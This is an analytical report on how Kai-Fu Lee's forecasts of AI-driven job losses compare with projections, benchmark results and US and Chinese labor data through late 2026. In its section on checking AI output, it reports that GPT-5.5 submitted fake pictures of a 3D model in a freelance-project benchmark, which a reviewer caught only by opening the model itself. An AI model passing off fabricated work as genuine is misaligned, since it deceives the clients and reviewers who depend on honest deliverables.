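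Whether Lee expects people and AI to work well together depends on the job. He thinks AI could take over the 60 percent of a teacher's work that is routine, such as setting drills and exams, and leave more time for mentoring. He doesn't believe executives who say that AI will free their office staff for more complex work. "How many more complex things are there?" he asked the Economic Club, adding that an employer would rather hire someone already trained. He cited a Chinese games company that used AI to generate its images and went from 1,300 employees to 800 in a month. He did not name the company, and one firm that mostly needed images is weak evidence about offices in general.

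### The Chinese response

Chinese coverage was not especially alarmed at first. China Daily's 2017 report on his Chinese-language book covered the hopeful half of his message as well as the job losses. In January 2019 the paper's language-learning site ran *李开复:15年内,全球半数工作将被人工智能取代* ("Kai-Fu Lee: AI will replace half of the world's jobs within 15 years"). The article quotes no critics, but it is a poor guide to Chinese opinion because it is a translation from Britain's Daily Mail, with notes on English vocabulary.

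A more substantial disagreement appeared in September 2018, when Lee warned in a Bloomberg column that AI would hurt developing countries, including China and India, because it excels at the repetitive work they do cheaply. Sixth Tone's *Will an AI Revolution Help or Hurt China's Labor Market?* contrasted this warning with a forecast PwC published the same day. The warning is also in tension with Lee's other statements. In 2017 he named China as one of the two countries that could afford to look after displaced workers, and in 2018 he suggested that a strong state like China's might handle a jobs crisis better than the American system.

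PwC's *The net impact of AI and related technologies on jobs in China* expected AI, robots and similar technologies to displace 26 percent of China's jobs between 2017 and 2037. It also expected them to create jobs equal to 38 percent of the 2017 total, because higher productivity would raise incomes and spending. (That 38 percent has nothing to do with the 38 percent of American jobs that Lee borrowed from PwC for his own calculation.)

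| Sector | Jobs displaced | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 21% | 50% | +29% (97 million) |
| Construction | 25% | 48% | +23% (14 million) |
| Industry | 36% | 39% | +3% (4 million) |
| Agriculture | 27% | 16% | −10% (−22 million) |
| All | 26% | 38% | +12% (93 million) |

PwC's projected net gain in Chinese jobs is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If AI created a third fewer jobs than PwC expected, 198 million instead of 297 million, China would lose about 6 million overall. PwC also warned that millions of people would have to change careers and perhaps move. PwC and Lee both expected AI to displace a great many jobs, and they disagree mainly about how many new ones will appear.

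Lee later moved some way toward PwC's view. He told People's Daily in 2025 that cars and computers had not reduced the total number of jobs. He said that labeling data for AI already employed tens of millions of people and that within five years AI would create ten times as many new jobs. Goldfisher reported that Lee also told an audience in San Francisco that year that AI would ultimately create new jobs, which suggests he was not just softening his message for the Chinese state press.

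Chinese commentators in 2026 disagree among themselves much as Americans do. In Yicai's *AI就业末日为何不会到来* (2026), the law scholar Zheng Youde argues that no AI "jobs apocalypse" is coming, because cheaper work creates demand for more of it. His evidence is nearly all American, including a change of mind by Altman, who had expected AI to eliminate many entry-level office jobs. But he ends close to Lee's position, saying the real danger is AI advancing faster than society can adapt. Liu Ning, a robotics professor interviewed in China Daily's *Artificial intelligence not all doom and gloom for jobs* (2026), sees simple, repetitive jobs shrinking while new ones appear in robot maintenance and data collection. The economist Cai Fang is gloomier, warning that AI could replace jobs, worsen inequality and hold back growth (reported in Zhou, *The Economic Singularity*, 2026).

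Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs*, thinks Lee's tax-funded scheme is much more likely in China because its government has been quick to regulate AI. But a government that regulates quickly will not necessarily tax its AI companies to support the unemployed. Lee told the Financial Times that people in China generally don't expect one company to reach AGI and crush the rest, whereas he says American companies do.

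Even if he is right about that, Chinese experts worry about existential risk too. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, has said that AI poses "existential risks". At a 2026 event with the American senator Bernie Sanders, transcribed by the newsletter Pekingnology, the AI researcher Zeng Yi said that nobody yet has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe.

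## How has the forecast held up by the end of 2026?

Lee has said twice that events are proving him right, but about two different forecasts. In March 2024, Ma reported, he called his prediction that AI would displace 50 percent of jobs by 2027 "uncannily accurate". On December 2, 2026, he said that 40 percent "would be a very conservative estimate". Ganglani connects this remark with Lee's 2019 forecast that AI would replace about 40 percent of the world's jobs within fifteen years, or by 2034.

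The second verdict follows from the first, because anyone who thought in 2024 that half of all jobs would go by 2027 already believed that 40 percent by 2034 was too low.

Lee cited no job losses on either occasion. In 2024 he said he had been "a little nervous" about his critics until generative AI appeared and everybody else came to accept the pace he had predicted. In 2026 his reason was that language models and agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had improved faster than he predicted. Both are reasons to think that more jobs can technically be automated, but they don't show how many people AI has displaced.

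### What AI can do

The evidence supports Lee on the speed of AI progress. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes GDPval, a test for which OpenAI's economists chose the most time-consuming tasks in the 44 occupations that matter most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote and graded 1,320 tasks, which take a person about seven hours each. On a subset of 220 tasks, graders preferred the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, to a professional's or called it a tie 83 percent of the time.

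Tawil also cites an older study, which found that GPT-4, with suitable software built around it, could speed up more than half of the tasks of over 46 percent of workers. That figure is similar to Lee's, but workers whose tasks can be sped up won't necessarily lose their jobs.

AI does much worse at delivering whole projects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed through the website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, video, data analysis and web development. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed on 16.1 percent, as the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan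 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

Some of that jump came from the setup. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project while its rivals could spend $50, and a second AI agent checked the work and sent it back for corrections. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but even if Fable 5 had failed all the rest, it would have scored 14.6 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for the nearest rival. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so the top score would probably be higher by December.

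The research group Epoch AI tested the newest models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reported that the two best models met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. A report that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still need a person to redo much of it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

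All of these tests involve work that people do at a computer. *The Employment Situation* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, shows that about 60 million of America's 164 million workers were in service, construction, farming, repair, factory and transport occupations in October 2026. Much of that work is physical. If machines could do none of those jobs, software would have to do 63 percent of all the others to reach Lee's 40 percent, and 79 percent to reach 50 percent. The others include nurses, teachers and shop assistants, who can't do their jobs solely at a computer either. Robots will do some of the physical work, but it is hard to conclude from a 16 percent pass rate on freelance projects that 40 percent of all American jobs are technically automatable today. The book allowed until 2028 to 2038 for that, and at the recent pace of improvement it could still come true.

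### How many jobs have gone

The official figures do not show job losses on the scale of Lee's ten-year forecast. In October 2026 the United States had 159.3 million payroll jobs and 4.1 percent unemployment, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, and revisions took 78,000 off the counts for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Over the whole year, the country still gained an average of 71,000 jobs a month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

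Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November, but the labor force also shrank by 178,000. Someone who loses a job to AI and gives up looking doesn't count as unemployed, so the official rate could leave out some displaced workers. The number left out can't be very large, though. In October about 6 million people outside the labor force said they wanted a job, and counting all of them as unemployed would raise the rate to only 7.4 percent.

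The ten-year version of the forecast would require half of all jobs to disappear by the end of 2027. Payrolls stood at about 159.2 million after November's losses and revisions, so employers would have to cut about 79.6 million jobs in thirteen months. That is 6.1 million a month, about a thousand times as many as they cut in November.

That calculation is a little unfair to Lee because it looks only at the total. AI could have taken many jobs since 2017 while the economy created others. It could also have displaced workers without anyone being fired, by removing the need to fill a post. The best evidence for this comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. By the report's definition, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have 33.4 million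 if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the report's explanation that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Even if AI caused all of it, 1.5 million is less than 1 percent of US payroll jobs.

Young workers seem to be the most affected. Tawil cites a Stanford preprint from November 2025 that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to other workers since ChatGPT came out. Older workers saw no such change. Irwin and Brown add that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent lower than usual, while the share barely changed in the economy as a whole.

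Other research suggests that people are blaming AI for older problems. The economists Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak found that the gap in unemployment between young college graduates and high-school graduates is the narrowest since the late 1970s, mostly because graduates have been finding jobs more slowly for decades. The trend began well before the pandemic or AI, according to a summary by the education group All4Ed (2026). This is a strong objection to treating graduates' troubles in general as proof of AI's effects, but a weaker one to the Stanford finding, which compares young people in occupations more and less exposed to AI.

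PwC found in June 2026 that companies using AI heavily were adding staff faster than the companies least exposed to it (Fortune, 2026). This seems to count against Lee's one-to-one replacement, but it fits his ground-up disruption fairly well, since in that case the jobs disappear at rival companies. Growing companies may also have more money to spend on AI. The results also suggest that entry-level jobs are a shrinking share of the new jobs.

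China's official figures show no jobs crisis either. Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) puts urban unemployment at 5.1 percent in October 2026 and at an average of 5.2 percent for the first ten months, the same as a year earlier. For people aged 30 to 59, the rate had been 3.9 percent for four months running. These urban figures would leave out a migrant worker who lost a factory job and went home to a village, but a fall of anything close to half in Chinese employment would still be obvious.

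In *Workforce in motion*, the McKinsey Global Institute's Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that by 2035 automation could reduce the demand for American labor by the equivalent of 36 million jobs, about 23 percent of current employment and roughly half of Lee's share. They expect growth to create more than 40 million jobs (Ganglani gives the figure as 41 million). About 11 million workers might have to change occupation, with a range from 6 to 16 million, and only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. These estimates depend on a model's assumptions, so they can't yet confirm or refute Lee's forecast.

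### Did office work go first?

In 2017 Lee said that AI would reach office work before most manual work, and he repeated the point in 2024. The evidence so far tends to support him. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) cites a separate Burning Glass analysis suggesting that workers without degrees may be enjoying their best job market in years. But the decades-long decline that Cline and Kaymak describe would also help to produce that pattern.

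The industry figures are mixed. The information industry, which includes publishing, software and telecommunications, lost 33,000 jobs between August and October 2026, and unemployment among its workers was 6.4 percent. Professional and business services, which also employ many office workers, had gained 269,000 jobs in a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. "White-collar" may be too broad a category to be useful here. Ramírez and colleagues expect employment to fall mostly in lower-paid work such as office support, retail and transport, and to grow in management.

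Lee's forecasts for particular occupations have fared unevenly:

- **Drivers.** Lee's earliest deadline for drivers in China falls in 2028, and the one for American drivers in 2033, so it is too early to call him wrong. The monthly US figures put drivers in the same group as warehouse workers, which makes them a poor guide, but couriers and messengers gained 71,000 jobs between February and October 2026. Mass displacement of American drivers had evidently not begun.
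- **Customer service.** Lee put this first in MIT Technology Review when he listed the routine work that AI would transform. Most customer service representatives belong to the office and administrative support group, which still employed 16.2 million Americans in October, with 3.7 percent unemployment. A steep fall in call-center jobs could be hidden inside so large a group, so this doesn't settle much.
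- **Radiologists.** Lee expected radiology to be among the fields that ground-up disruption hit hardest. Geoffrey Hinton had gone further in 2016, telling hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the United States now has more than 500 approved AI imaging products and a shortage of radiologists. Lee's deadline has not passed, but the job market has moved in the opposite direction.
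- **Creative work.** Lee used to think this was relatively safe, and here his order looks wrong. Software that generates images arrived well before robots that could replace most manual workers, and by December 2026 he was listing brainstorming among the work most at risk. The job cuts at the Chinese games company he described in 2024 point the same way. It isn't all decline, however. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, and bigger budgets for some freelancers don't rule out less work for others.

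### Why capability runs ahead of job loss

Radiology shows most clearly why workers can keep their jobs even when a machine can do the work. Besides reading a scan, a radiologist checks it against the patient's history, decides how urgent it is, explains it to other doctors and signs the report. According to Chicago Booth Review, *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, argues that most jobs are similar bundles of tasks that one person has to do together.

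What happens next depends on demand. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the hours in an occupation, and customers then buy *D* times as much of its output. Employment becomes

*D* × (1 − *s*)

times what it was before. If AI takes over a fifth of the hours, demand has to grow by 25 percent to keep everybody in work. If it takes over half, demand has to double. An aging population has been sending radiologists more scans, which helps to explain why they are still in short supply. Supermarket checkouts are a less cheerful case. Tawil imagines a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one person to watch them. Shoppers won't buy four times as many groceries because the checkout is automatic, so three of the jobs go.

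Checking AI's work takes time too. Tawil points out that an AI model that is right 99 percent of the time may still need a person to check everything, since nobody knows in advance where the mistakes are. Mistakes can also be hard to spot. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a reviewer could tell they were fake only by opening the 3D model itself. Lee partly accepts this point, since he wants a human to answer for every important task. Licensing rules in medicine and law often require this too.

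For now, hiring a freelancer is also often cheaper than using AI. The 240 freelance projects were worth about $600 each on average. At the $150 limit, a client who tried Fable 5 on all of them could spend about $930 for each acceptable result, not counting the cost of checking which results were acceptable. A client who could guess which projects suited the AI would spend much less per acceptable result, and falling prices will change the comparison.

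Companies also take a long time to reorganize around a new technology. Lee told the December conference that most chief executives treat AI as software, which they ask the technology department to install and then leave alone. He meant this as criticism, but it is also a good explanation of why his ten-year forecast is failing.

Lee argues that all this only postpones the outcome. He wrote in MIT Technology Review in 2018 that even if companies replaced jobs only in part and moved the affected staff elsewhere, "that won't stop the inevitable". China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists and technologists, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could cause large-scale job displacement and that governments had to prepare now. Their statement was about the next ten years, so low unemployment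 in 2026 doesn't contradict it.

Lee is probably right that several of the obstacles are temporary. Models will make fewer mistakes, prices will fall, and companies that were slow to reorganize will copy the ones that did it well or lose business to them. But a society can go on requiring a human to sign off on work and be accountable for it for as long as it likes. And if cheaper work leads people to buy enough more of it, the jobs will survive even after every company has adopted the technology. Lee's answer in 2018 was that it would be "dangerous to assume" new jobs would appear this time as they had before. That is a good reason to prepare for large job losses, but it doesn't show that they are inevitable.
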